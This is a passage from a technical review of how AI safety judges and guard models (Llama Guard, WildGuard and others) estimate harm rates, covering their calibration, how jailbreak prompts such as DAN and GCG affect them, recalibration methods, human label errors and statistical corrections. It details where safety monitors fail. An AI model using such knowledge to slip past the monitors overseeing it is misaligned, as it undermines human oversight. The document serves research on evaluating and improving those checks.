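| Six general-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

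The guards raised fewer false flags and were better calibrated than the average general-purpose model. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage, since their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

### Guards under attack

Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 public datasets. Six screened both users' prompts and the model's answers, and three screened only answers. WildGuard was the best calibrated on prompts, with an average ECE of 14.4%, and MD-Judge was the best on answers, with 11.4%. The worst average was about 28% on each task. For several guards, most verdicts had a confidence above 90%, far more than their accuracy justified.

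As in *Safety-Flag*, the averages conceal large differences. The first version of Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on the harmful requests from HarmBench. WildGuard showed the opposite pattern, with 33.8% on OpenAI's dataset and 6.3% on the HarmBench requests.

Liu and colleagues then used prompts altered with *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting a model to break its rules. Calibration was generally worse on these prompts than on the answers to them. WildGuard's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 92.8% on the prompts, but its ECE was 34.9%. Overconfidence alone can't explain that gap, because an F1 score that high means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong. Many correct verdicts must therefore have had low confidence, so a judge's confidence on jailbreak prompts may be too low as well as too high. Calibration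 on the answers also depended on which model had written them.

Newer guards aren't clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE across seven benchmarks of 12.7% for Llama Guard 4, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3. Three sizes of Qwen3Guard averaged between 13.8% and 16.6%.

### Larger and newer judges

Most of the judges above are small open models; Hu's six have 7 to 32 billion parameters. They're cheap to run and provide token probabilities, but companies often use much stronger models for published safety statistics. Hu also tested two commercial models. GPT-4.1 mini flagged 5.7% of harmless items, missed 24.9% of harmful ones and had an ECE of 0.146, which is in the same range as the better open models. GPT-5.4 mini flagged 9.7% of harmless items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones, but it doesn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate ECE the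 same way.

Other evidence on strong judges comes mainly from tasks unrelated to harm. Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong. Each model had to pick the better answer and state its confidence.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence |
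|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.4% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 12.1% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2% |

The more accurate judges in this table were also better calibrated, largely because nearly all of them were very confident, and the accurate ones' confidence was closer to their accuracy. GPT-4o's stated confidence was better calibrated than confidence estimated from agreement among ten answers per question (ECE of 47.1%) or from token probabilities (45.1%). Agreement can be misleading because a model that makes the same mistake ten times gets a confidence of 100%.

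Hsiao had more recent models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources, using 2,700 examples. With a basic prompt, the calibration error was 12.7% for GPT-5.4, 10.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older GPT-4o did better, at 8.0%. Hsiao then warned the judges that they had been overconfident in the past and had them argue for both verdicts before deciding. This lowered the three newer models' errors to 9.1%, 8.1% and 11.2%. When Hsiao tested each change separately, nearly all of the improvement came from the warning.

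*ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests confidence on general questions, reports an ECE of about 0.07 for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.34 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Calibration can be worse on unusual tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to guess which answer a seventeen-year-old had written. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the guess was right or tended to be higher when the guess was wrong.

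Strong judges also differ in the direction of their errors. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude wrongly failed answers more than three times as often as they wrongly passed them. GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced, so its pass rate of 66.3% was close to the legal experts' 67.7%. Gemini's pass rate was less accurate, even though Gemini agreed with the experts slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did, after allowing for chance.

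All of this is indirect evidence about harm. It suggests that stronger models can be much better calibrated than the worst judges in *Safety-Flag*, but calibration errors of around 10% are still common, and measuring how often rare harms occur requires far smaller errors.

### Why judges are overconfident

One likely cause of overconfidence is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Suppose 70% of items of a certain kind are harmful and the model earns one point for each correct verdict. If it answers "harmful" at random 70% of the time, it earns an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points per item. If it always answers "harmful", it earns 0.7. The reward therefore pushes the probability of "harmful" toward 1, although the right probability is 0.7. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues on similar grounds that overconfidence is a structural result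 of rewarding models only for whether their whole answer is correct.

Training a model to predict labels instead minimises the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. For the items in this example, the NLL is lowest when the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.7. According to work by Xie and colleagues (2026), cited in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, this kind of training tends to produce calibrated confidence, while optimising for rewards tends to produce overconfidence.

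Inflated stated confidence may also come from a small set of components inside the language model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found components that produce high confidence scores whether or not the answer is correct, and changing only ten of them greatly improved calibration. The study used only models already trained to follow instructions, so it couldn't show whether that training caused the problem.

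Harm judges can also be confident that a harmless answer is harmful, partly because they are judging the prompt. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of Llama Guard a user's prompt followed by a blank answer, which can't be harmful. When the prompt was safe, the guards gave the blank answer a probability of about 62% to 63% of being safe. When the prompt was unsafe, that fell to between 16% and 29%. This could inflate an attack success rate, because every prompt in such a test asks for something harmful. Yang and colleagues found a related error in language-model judges, which overrated useless replies that agree to a harmful request but provide nothing, even when the judges were told to treat such replies as harmless.

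### Wording and the order of options

Changing a judge's prompt can change its scores even when the task stays the same. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested this on seven models that read both images and text, using two benchmarks. They wrote 15 versions of a safety prompt, all asking for the same binary judgment, given as the first token of the answer. The standard deviation of an item's score across the 15 versions averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark, so an item could easily score 0.3 with one wording and 0.7 with another. With a typical prompt, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points.

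Averaging an item's scores across all 15 prompts gave a lower NLL than even the best single prompt in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Averaging across three prompts gave about 60% of the improvement that 15 did. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) averages across judges instead, using the probabilities from at least three to measure how harmful the responses to a test question are. Averaging reduces errors that differ between prompts or judges, but not those they share. If every prompt makes the judge score harmless items too high, the average will also be too high.

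Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" to test how the order of the options affects verdicts. In four of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the swap changed whether the judge mostly flagged harmless items or mostly missed harmful ones. On the moral judgments, the share of harmless items OLMo flagged rose from 3% to 73%, and the share of harmful items it missed fell from 80% to 2%. Overall, it went from flagging about 12% of items to about 85%. Rewording the instructions changed the main type of error in only one of 12 cases, but it still cut Llama's false positive rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous from 97% to 49%. Harm rates from two studies that use the same judge are therefore hard to compare if the judge prompts differ.

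### Recalibrating the scores

Researchers can correct scores by using a labelled sample to fit a *calibration map*, a function that turns each score into a better probability. The three most common methods are temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

*Temperature scaling* first converts the score to log-odds, ln(S / (1 − S)), where 0 stands for even odds. It divides this by a number T, the temperature, and converts the result back into a probability. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the new score is

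S′ = σ( ln(S / (1 − S)) / T )

The analyst chooses the T that gives the lowest NLL on the labelled sample. If T is greater than 1, every score moves toward 0.5, which makes an overconfident judge less confident. No score crosses 0.5, and the order of the scores doesn't change.

*Platt scaling* adds a second parameter:

S′ = σ( a × ln(S / (1 − S)) + b )

The parameter a is equivalent to 1/T, and b moves all the scores up or down, so the map can correct a judge that scores everything too high. Temperature scaling can't do this.

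*Isotonic regression* doesn't assume a particular curve. It looks for the function g that never decreases as the score rises and that minimises

Σ (Yᵢ − g(Sᵢ))²

where Yᵢ is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one. In practice, it averages neighbouring groups that are out of order. Suppose four equally large groups, from lowest to highest score, contain 0%, 20%, 10% and 60% harmful items. The middle two are out of order, so both get 15%, and the new scores are 0, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.6. This flexibility takes more data, and it can fail for rare harms. If one in 1,000 low-scoring items is harmful, a few hundred labels will probably include none of them, and the map will give that whole group a score of zero.

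Temperature scaling worked well in *Safety-Flag* as measured by ECE, but it changed no verdicts. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, so all six models were overconfident. Scaling reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, for example from 0.198 to 0.035 for Mistral. But Llama still flagged 85% of the harmless items and OLMo still missed 54% of the harmful ones, so a harm rate from counting flags would be exactly as wrong as before.

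### How a better ECE can give a worse total

Temperature scaling changes the sum of scores, often for the worse. For example, a harmless item with a score of 0.01 has log-odds of ln(0.01 / 0.99) = −4.60. Dividing them by a temperature of 3 gives −1.53, which raises the score to σ(−1.53), or about 0.18. At Llama's temperature of 9, the score would be about 0.38.

Temperature scaling can have a large effect on a total. In an earlier example, a judge scored every harmless answer 0.01, so its average score was 1.1%, or 11 times the true harm rate of 0.1%. If that judge scores every harmful answer 0.99, scaling with a temperature of 3 raises the average to 17.8%, or 178 times the true rate.

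A benchmark in which half the answers are harmful wouldn't reveal the problem, because the average score would be 50% both before and after scaling. As T increases, all scores approach 0.5, and so does their average, which is far too high for ordinary traffic. The high temperatures in *Safety-Flag* reflect how often confident verdicts were wrong on difficult test items. Most answers in ordinary use are easier, and a judge may be right to give them scores near zero.

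Platt scaling and isotonic regression help with totals because they make the average new score equal the harm rate on the labelled sample used to fit them. Temperature scaling doesn't guarantee this. The parameter b can also undo the inflation in the example. With a = 1/3 and b = −4, an item scored 0.01 gets a new score of 0.004 instead of 0.18. But the analyst can find the right b only from a sample in which harm is about as common as in the traffic, because a map fitted to a balanced benchmark will reproduce that benchmark's 50% harm rate.

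A map can also lose much of its benefit on other data. Weng and colleagues used labels from one benchmark to choose the best combination of prompt and map for each model. The average ECE was 0.042 on new items from that benchmark and 0.133 on the other one. Scoring every item 0.403, the share of unsafe items in the training data, gave an even lower ECE on both benchmarks because their harm rates happened to be similar, but a constant score couldn't have detected any difference between those rates.

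Some methods need no labels, but they are particularly risky for harm rates. *Contextual calibration* divides the probability of each verdict by the probability the judge gives that verdict for a blank input, and rescales the two results to add up to 1. Liu and colleagues report that WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction assigns any prompt with that score a 50% probability of harm. On HarmBench's harmful requests, this improved WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 0.1%, but on OpenAI's moderation dataset it worsened ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%.

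*Batch calibration* replaces the blank input with the judge's average over a batch of unlabelled items. An item with an average score then gets 0.5, whether the batch came from a jailbreak test or from ordinary conversations. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method did poorly in their tests because the share of harmful items differed so much between datasets. That share is the harm rate, and batch calibration removes most of the information about it from the scores.

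## Errors and disagreement in the human labels

Researchers measure a judge's sensitivity, false positive rate and calibration by comparing its outputs with human labels. Those labels contain mistakes, and people disagree about what counts as harmful. When harm is rare, even a small share of wrong labels can change the estimated harm rate severalfold.

### How wrong labels change the rate

Human annotators have a sensitivity and a false positive rate too, so the formula for the flagged share applies to them. Suppose 0.5% of answers are harmful, and annotators recognise all of these but wrongly mark 1% of the harmless answers as harmful. They report a harm rate of

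100% × 0.5% + 1% × 99.5% = 1.495%

This is three times the true rate, even with a perfectly random sample and faultless statistics.

When annotators mistakenly label harmless answers as harmful, an accurate judge appears to miss harm. Suppose 500 of 100,000 answers are harmful, and the annotators mark those 500 plus 995 harmless ones. A perfect judge flags only the 500, so its measured sensitivity is 500 / 1,495, or 33%. An analyst who corrects the judge's count for this apparent shortfall will roughly triple it, and so report the annotators' harm rate of 1.5% instead of the true 0.5%.

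On a balanced benchmark, annotators' misses distort a judge's measured error rates more than their false alarms do. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless answers, annotators with a 1% false positive rate produce only five wrong labels, and a perfect judge's measured sensitivity is 99%. But if the annotators miss 20% of the harmful answers and make no other mistakes, 100 harmful answers are labeled "harmless". The perfect judge flags all 100, so its measured false positive rate is 100 / 600, or 17%. An analyst who applied that rate to ordinary traffic, where the judge flags 0.5% of answers, would conclude that all its flags could be false.

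Errors that the judge shares with the annotators are harder to detect than independent errors. Suppose the judge catches all harmful answers and flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Judge and annotators err independently | Judge and annotators err on the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's measured sensitivity | 34% | 100% |
| Judge's measured false positive rate | 1.0% | 0% |
| Harm rate according to the labels | 1.5% | 1.5% |
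| True harm rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If the judge's errors are independent of the annotators', the analyst can tell from the low measured sensitivity that something is wrong, and would find most of the bad labels by rereading the disputed answers. But if they make the same errors, the judge looks perfect and there are no disputed answers to reread. Shared errors are likely if the same features mislead people and models, such as violent language in a harmless story, or if the judge was trained on labels from similar annotators.

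### Errors in safety datasets

Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely, partly because researchers look for errors in different ways. In *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 recorded runs by AI agents, five of the paper's authors checked every run. They changed the overall verdict on only five runs, four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. They also made 165 corrections to the finer labels, which describe the source of the risk, the type of failure and the resulting harm. The reviewers were deciding whether existing labels had enough support, so they may have kept some labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

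*CourtGuard* (2026) reports a much higher figure. It describes a judge made of language models that debate each answer using a written safety policy. Human reviewers overturned 14.7% of the labels in a sample from BeaverTails and 14.4% in a sample from ToxicChat, two public datasets of chatbot conversations. But they checked only items that the judge had flagged, and they read its reasoning first, which may have swayed them. This kind of audit can find harmful items labeled "safe" but not harmless items that both the dataset and the judge label harmful.

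Checking only disputed items also inflates the judge's measured accuracy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes a substantial part of guards' apparent errors to bad benchmark labels. It recalculates its own guard's scores after correcting labels on items the guard seemed to have got wrong, though it found that most of the guard's false flags were real errors. Each such correction can only raise the score. Suppose a judge and the labels disagree on 100 of 1,000 items, and reviewers side with the judge on 40 of them. The judge's measured accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. If the judge and the labels are both wrong on another 40 items, which nobody rechecks, its true accuracy is still 90%.

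Language models can still help find suspicious labels. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that they could do this with high precision in datasets such as film and product reviews, but whether a review is positive is usually clearer than whether an answer is harmful. One supposed labelling error in *CourtGuard* is a "safe" label on an answer about treating diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. The policy forbids false information that could harm the public, but the original annotator may have read the answer correctly and applied a different standard.

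### Mistakes and real disagreement

Some labels differ because a person misread an answer or clicked the wrong button, and that person would probably choose another label on a second look. Other differences persist however carefully people read. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two causes. A task is ambiguous if there isn't enough information to settle on one interpretation, as with an insult that might be a joke between friends. It is vague if the instructions don't say where to draw the line, for example between rudeness and harassment.

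*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) measured disagreement by having far more people than usual label the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States from different age and ethnic groups, then excluded 19 for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 each rated every conversation by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A rating counted as unsafe if any answer was "yes". About 33% of the ratings were unsafe, 6% were unsure and the rest were safe.

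Each conversation also had a label from an in-house trust and safety expert, which a group of five experts had verified. This label differed from the raters' majority verdict on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert considered 30% of the conversations unsafe, and only the majority considered another 4% unsafe. The expert labels therefore gave a harm rate 26 percentage points higher than the majority vote did. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of opinion from rater error and poor task design.

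Disagreement can also arise when raters consider more than one label reasonable but have to choose one. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are clearly harmful, 70 are clearly harmless, and both people and the judge regard the other 20 as borderline. If people label the borderline answers "harmless" and the judge labels them "harmful", the harm rate will be 10% by people's labels and 30% by the judge's, although they see every answer the same way. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen when raters could select every reasonable label.

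In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the study, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show how much a borderline option can matter. They used online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The dataset doesn't distinguish "not toxic" from "hard to say", so they varied the share of raters in that combined group whom they assumed would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable label. If none would have, a comment counts as toxic when half the raters called it toxic. If 40% would have, it counts as toxic when only a sixth of the raters did. With the share set at zero, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same decision as the raters on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. With it set at 40%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with them on 42% and Mistral Small on 100%.

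### Majority share or average share

When raters really disagree, "harm rate" can mean the share of answers that a majority calls harmful or the average share of raters who object to each answer. These two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose five raters each review 100 answers from each of two models. If three raters object to the same 20 answers from the first model and nobody objects to the rest, its harm rate is 20% by majority and 12% by average. If two raters object to the same 40 answers from the second model and nobody objects to the rest, its harm rate is 0% by majority and 16% by average.

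| | Answers that raters object to | Majority calls harmful | Average share who object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 answers by all five raters, 40 by one rater | 2% | 10% |
| Model B | 8 answers by three raters | 8% | 4.8% |

Model B is four times as harmful as model A by majority vote, but model A is about twice as harmful as model B by the average share of raters who object. The majority vote suits a rule that an answer either breaks or doesn't, while the average is more informative about how often users will object to what they read.

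The choice of target also determines how to use a judge's scores. Suppose a judge predicts exactly what share of raters would object to each answer. Averaging its scores for model A correctly gives 10% as the average share of raters who object, while classify and count with a threshold of 0.5 correctly gives 2% as the share of answers that a majority considers harmful. A score of 0.2 for a disputed answer is calibrated for the first target but too high for the second, since the majority does not consider that answer harmful.

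The number of raters matters as well. One randomly chosen rater per answer is enough for an unbiased estimate of the average share, but the majority share depends on the size of the panel. Suppose 20% of a large population would object to each of model A's 40 disputed answers. In a random panel of three, at least two people object with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

so about four of the 40 answers will count as harmful, and the estimated rate will be about 6% instead of 2%. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on a single rating differed from those of the whole population on 30% of items.

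### Votes, experts and repeated labels

Majority voting removes most mistakes that are rare and independent. If three annotators each independently mark 1% of harmless answers as harmful, at least two of them do so on only 0.03% of those answers. In the opening example, this lowers the reported rate from 1.495% to 0.53%, close to the true 0.5%. If all three mislabel the same answers, the reported rate stays at 1.495%. Voting can also make subtle harm harder to detect. If each annotator independently recognises only 40% of harmful answers of some kind, a majority of three recognises about 35%.

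Having experts review every item is usually too expensive, so a team might send them only the items that annotators dispute or mark as harmful. For rare harms, reviewing everything marked as harmful is efficient. In the example, experts would review 1,495 of the 100,000 answers, which would remove every false alarm if they were always right. But to find harmful answers that the annotators missed, experts also have to read a random sample of the answers marked harmless. The DICES results suggest that experts may also replace the public's idea of harm with their own or their company's.

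Asking the same annotators to label some items again after a delay can reveal careless mistakes but not misunderstandings of the rules, because an annotator who misunderstands a rule will probably make the same error twice. A "maybe" option can reduce the number of ratings needed when raters consider both answers reasonable. In the simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without it.

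### Estimating errors without true labels

Latent-class models estimate how often each annotator or judge is wrong without any labels known to be correct. They treat the true label as an unobserved (latent) variable and infer it from the pattern of agreement. The best-known method is Dawid and Skene's (1979). *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes how it estimates the harm rate and each judge's error rates from the judges' verdicts alone.

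The calculation can start by treating the majority verdict on each item as true. It uses those provisional labels to estimate the harm rate and the sensitivity and false positive rate of each labeller, human or model. It then uses these estimates to calculate the probability that each item is harmful, giving more weight to the more accurate labellers. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

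This depends on *conditional independence*. Among harmful items, one labeller's misses must be unrelated to another's, and the same must be true of false flags among harmless items. For three labellers, the share of items that all of them flag is then

θ × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ + (1 − θ) × f₁ × f₂ × f₃

Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns. The shares of these patterns add up to 1, so they provide seven independent numbers. If the labellers do better than chance, these are enough to determine the seven unknowns: the harm rate, three sensitivities and three false positive rates.

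Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two diagnostic tests are enough to estimate disease rates and test error rates if researchers apply both tests to two populations with different disease rates. Each population provides three independent numbers, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns: two disease rates and two error rates for each test. The method also assumes conditional independence and that each test has the same error rates in both populations. The second assumption is doubtful for language-model judges. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so analysts can't generally apply error rates measured on one agent to another.

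Correlated errors can lead a latent-class model to estimate the wrong harm rate with high confidence. Suppose three judges catch every harmful answer, but all three wrongly flag the same 1% of harmless answers. If the true harm rate is 0.5%, all three flag the same 1.495% of answers and pass the rest. A latent-class model can fit these verdicts perfectly with a harm rate of 1.495% and three judges that make no errors.

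More generally, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) proved in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if the judges' errors can depend on one another in any way, their verdicts are compatible with every harm rate from 0% to 100%. Adding more judges or repeating the question doesn't narrow this range. Assuming that harmful items get at least as many flags on average as harmless ones doesn't narrow it either, because both groups could still get the same average number.

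Chen and colleagues instead calculate a range from limits on a judge's error rates, which have to come from outside evidence such as a labelled sample. If the judge catches at least a share a of harmful items and passes at least a share b of harmless ones, then

(flagged share − (1 − b)) / b ≤ θ ≤ flagged share / a

Suppose a judge flags 1.5% of answers, and it correctly flags at least 80% of harmful answers and correctly passes at least 99% of harmless ones. The harm rate is then between 0.5% and 1.9%. If the evidence supports only 98% for harmless answers, the lower limit is zero. This range is wide and doesn't assume independent errors, but it is valid only if the human labels used to set those minimum rates are correct.

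Errors by language-model judges are often strongly correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points to shared training data, model families and later training as reasons. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the effect on a task unrelated to safety. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges provided about as much information as

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

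independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of those unanimous "errors" could themselves be mistakes in the human labels.

### What agreement does not show

Researchers often support their labels or judges with an agreement statistic called *kappa*, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

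Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa measures it among larger groups. For both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa depends on how common harm is. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and the human labels are perfect. On a balanced sample, the judge agrees with the labels 95% of the time and kappa is 0.90. When 1% of items are harmful, it still agrees 95% of the time, but kappa falls to 0.26. The judge then flags 5.9% of items, almost six times the true rate. A judge with a kappa of 0.90 on a balanced benchmark may therefore still estimate the rate of a rare harm badly.

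Kappa can be low even when raters rarely disagree. For *CourtGuard*, three people labelled answers produced by nine kinds of prompts, most of them attacks. They were unanimous on 92% of the answers to one attack, DAN, but kappa was 0.527. For another attack, GCG, they were unanimous on 80%, yet kappa was 0.725. If three people labelled every answer, these figures imply that about 94% of the DAN labels were in the same category, so chance agreement was very high. The GCG labels were more evenly split.

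High agreement between language models doesn't show that they are right. Hu checked the labels in *Safety-Flag* by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items, about half of them harmful, without seeing the existing labels. Kappa with the existing labels was 0.89 for one model and 0.87 for the other, and kappa between the two models was 0.92. These values imply that both models contradicted the existing label on about six of the same items. If their disagreements with the labels were unrelated, there would be about one such item at most. Either those labels are wrong or the models share an error, and the agreement statistics don't show which. *Safety-Flag* also leaves out the most ambiguous items from one of its sources, those that people rated 3 on a toxicity scale from 1 to 5. Ordinary traffic includes such items, so agreement there may be lower.

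*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to judge whether AI agents carry out unethical requests in five languages. One author labelled 83 cases as harmful or not, without knowing which models had produced them, and agreed with the judge on 74 (kappa 0.78). Kappa was also 0.78 among judges from three companies on 607 cases. According to the paper, this second comparison "does not exclude correlated errors". The human check is more independent, but it covered only Portuguese, so it can't show whether the judge is equally accurate in Hindi or Chinese.

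To find errors that models share with the existing labels, people have to reread a random sample of the items on which the models and labels agree. For rare harms, that sample has to be large enough to catch very low error rates. If the true rate of harm is 0.1%, one shared false flag per 1,000 harmless answers is enough to double the estimate.

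## Correcting a rate with human labels from the same population

Human labels can correct a judge's total without making the judge more accurate. The methods below assume that the labels are right and that the labelled items come from the population the rate describes. Even when both assumptions hold, some standard corrections for a rare harm need ten times as many labels as an estimate that uses the labels alone. A better choice of which items to label can save far more work than a better formula.

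### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The share of items that a judge flags, p, depends on the harm rate θ, the sensitivity r and the false positive rate f:

p = f + (r − f)θ

Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

Subtracting f removes the flags the judge would raise even if nothing were harmful, and dividing by J = r − f scales the remainder back up.

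In the running example, with r = 90%, f = 1% and a flagged share of 1.089%, the correction gives (1.089% − 1%) / 0.89 = 0.1%, the true rate. This works because the analyst knows r and f exactly. The table shows the corrected rate for the same flagged share when the analyst's values are slightly off.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false positive rate | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00% | 0.100% |
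| 90% | 0.95% | 0.156% |
| 90% | 1.05% | 0.044% |
| 90% | 1.10% | −0.012% |
| 80% | 1.00% | 0.113% |
| 100% | 1.00% | 0.090% |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in f moves the corrected rate to roughly 0.04% or 0.16%, because the correction subtracts one number near 1% from another and the harm rate is the small difference between them. An error of ten percentage points in r barely changes the corrected rate.

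Medical surveys have the same difficulty. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applied the correction to a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would have been 5.7% if the test had flagged none of those 32 people, and −1.0% if it had flagged two.

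### Why rare harms need so many labels

Suppose the judge scores n items, and people label m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful items to estimate f and r. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)²

Lee and colleagues derive this from how much a small error in each input changes the result. An error in p changes the result by 1/J times that error, an error in f by (1 − θ)/J times, and an error in r by θ/J times. Squaring each factor, multiplying it by the variance of its input and adding the three products gives the formula.

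The variance therefore grows as 1/J². A J of 0.89 raises it by about a quarter, a J of 0.5 quadruples it, and a J of 0.1 multiplies it by 100. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a J of 0.09 for Mistral Large when it graded one model's answers to biology questions. The confidence interval for the graded model's corrected accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

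In the running example, J is high and the trouble comes from f. An analyst can make n very large because judging is cheap, and errors in r hardly matter because θ² is tiny. But estimating f to within 0.05 points, with 95% confidence, takes

1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0005² ≈ 152,000

labelled harmless items. The same calculation for a plain random sample, with θ in place of f, gives about 15,000 labels. When a share is small, the number of labels needed for a given margin is nearly proportional to the share, and here the false positive rate is ten times the harm rate. People would do ten times as much work to measure the judge's mistakes as to measure the harm directly.

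Lee and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed number of labels between harmless and harmful items. In this example, their approximate rule assigns about 29 harmless items for each harmful one, while the best ratio under the variance formula is about 330. The rule gives a lower ratio because it uses the flagged share in place of the true rate, and here the flagged share is 11 times too high. The difference has little effect on the width of the interval, since nearly all the labels go to harmless items either way.

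### Estimates below zero

The corrected rate is negative whenever the flagged share is lower than the estimated false positive rate. That can happen by chance, or because the judge makes fewer false flags on this traffic than on the labelled items. Most analysts replace a negative estimate with zero. The epidemiology company Ausvet's prevalence calculator displays "<0" instead, so the user can at least see that the inputs are inconsistent.

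Replacing negative estimates with zero, or *clipping*, makes the average estimate too high, because it removes the errors in one direction and keeps those in the other. Suppose a model never produces harmful answers and an analyst estimates f from 10,000 harmless items. Repeated estimates would average zero without clipping, but about 0.045% with it, because half of them would be zero and the rest positive. A company that averages clipped rates over many weeks or categories of harm would report harm that doesn't exist. It can avoid this by keeping the negative values until after averaging.

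A confidence interval also has to allow for uncertainty in r and f. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, tested several kinds of interval on about a million simulated data sets. The traditional intervals, most of which treat r and f as known, contained the true prevalence much less often than they should have. An interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014 worked well, as did a Bayesian model that restricts the prevalence to between 0 and 1 and so never gives a negative estimate. However, these results are weak evidence about rare harms, because the simulated prevalences were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and only about one of the 1,000 simulation settings would have had a prevalence below 0.1%.

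Lee and colleagues use the Lang–Reiczigel interval for language-model judges. The method adds one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each group of labelled items, so a judge that makes no mistakes on a small sample isn't treated as perfect. In their simulations, with 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones, the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw share almost never did, except at the few true rates where the judge's errors nearly cancelled. But the imaginary error has a large effect when harm is rare. If a judge flags none of 200 harmless items, the adjusted false positive rate is 1/202, or 0.5%, which is five times the harm rate in the running example.

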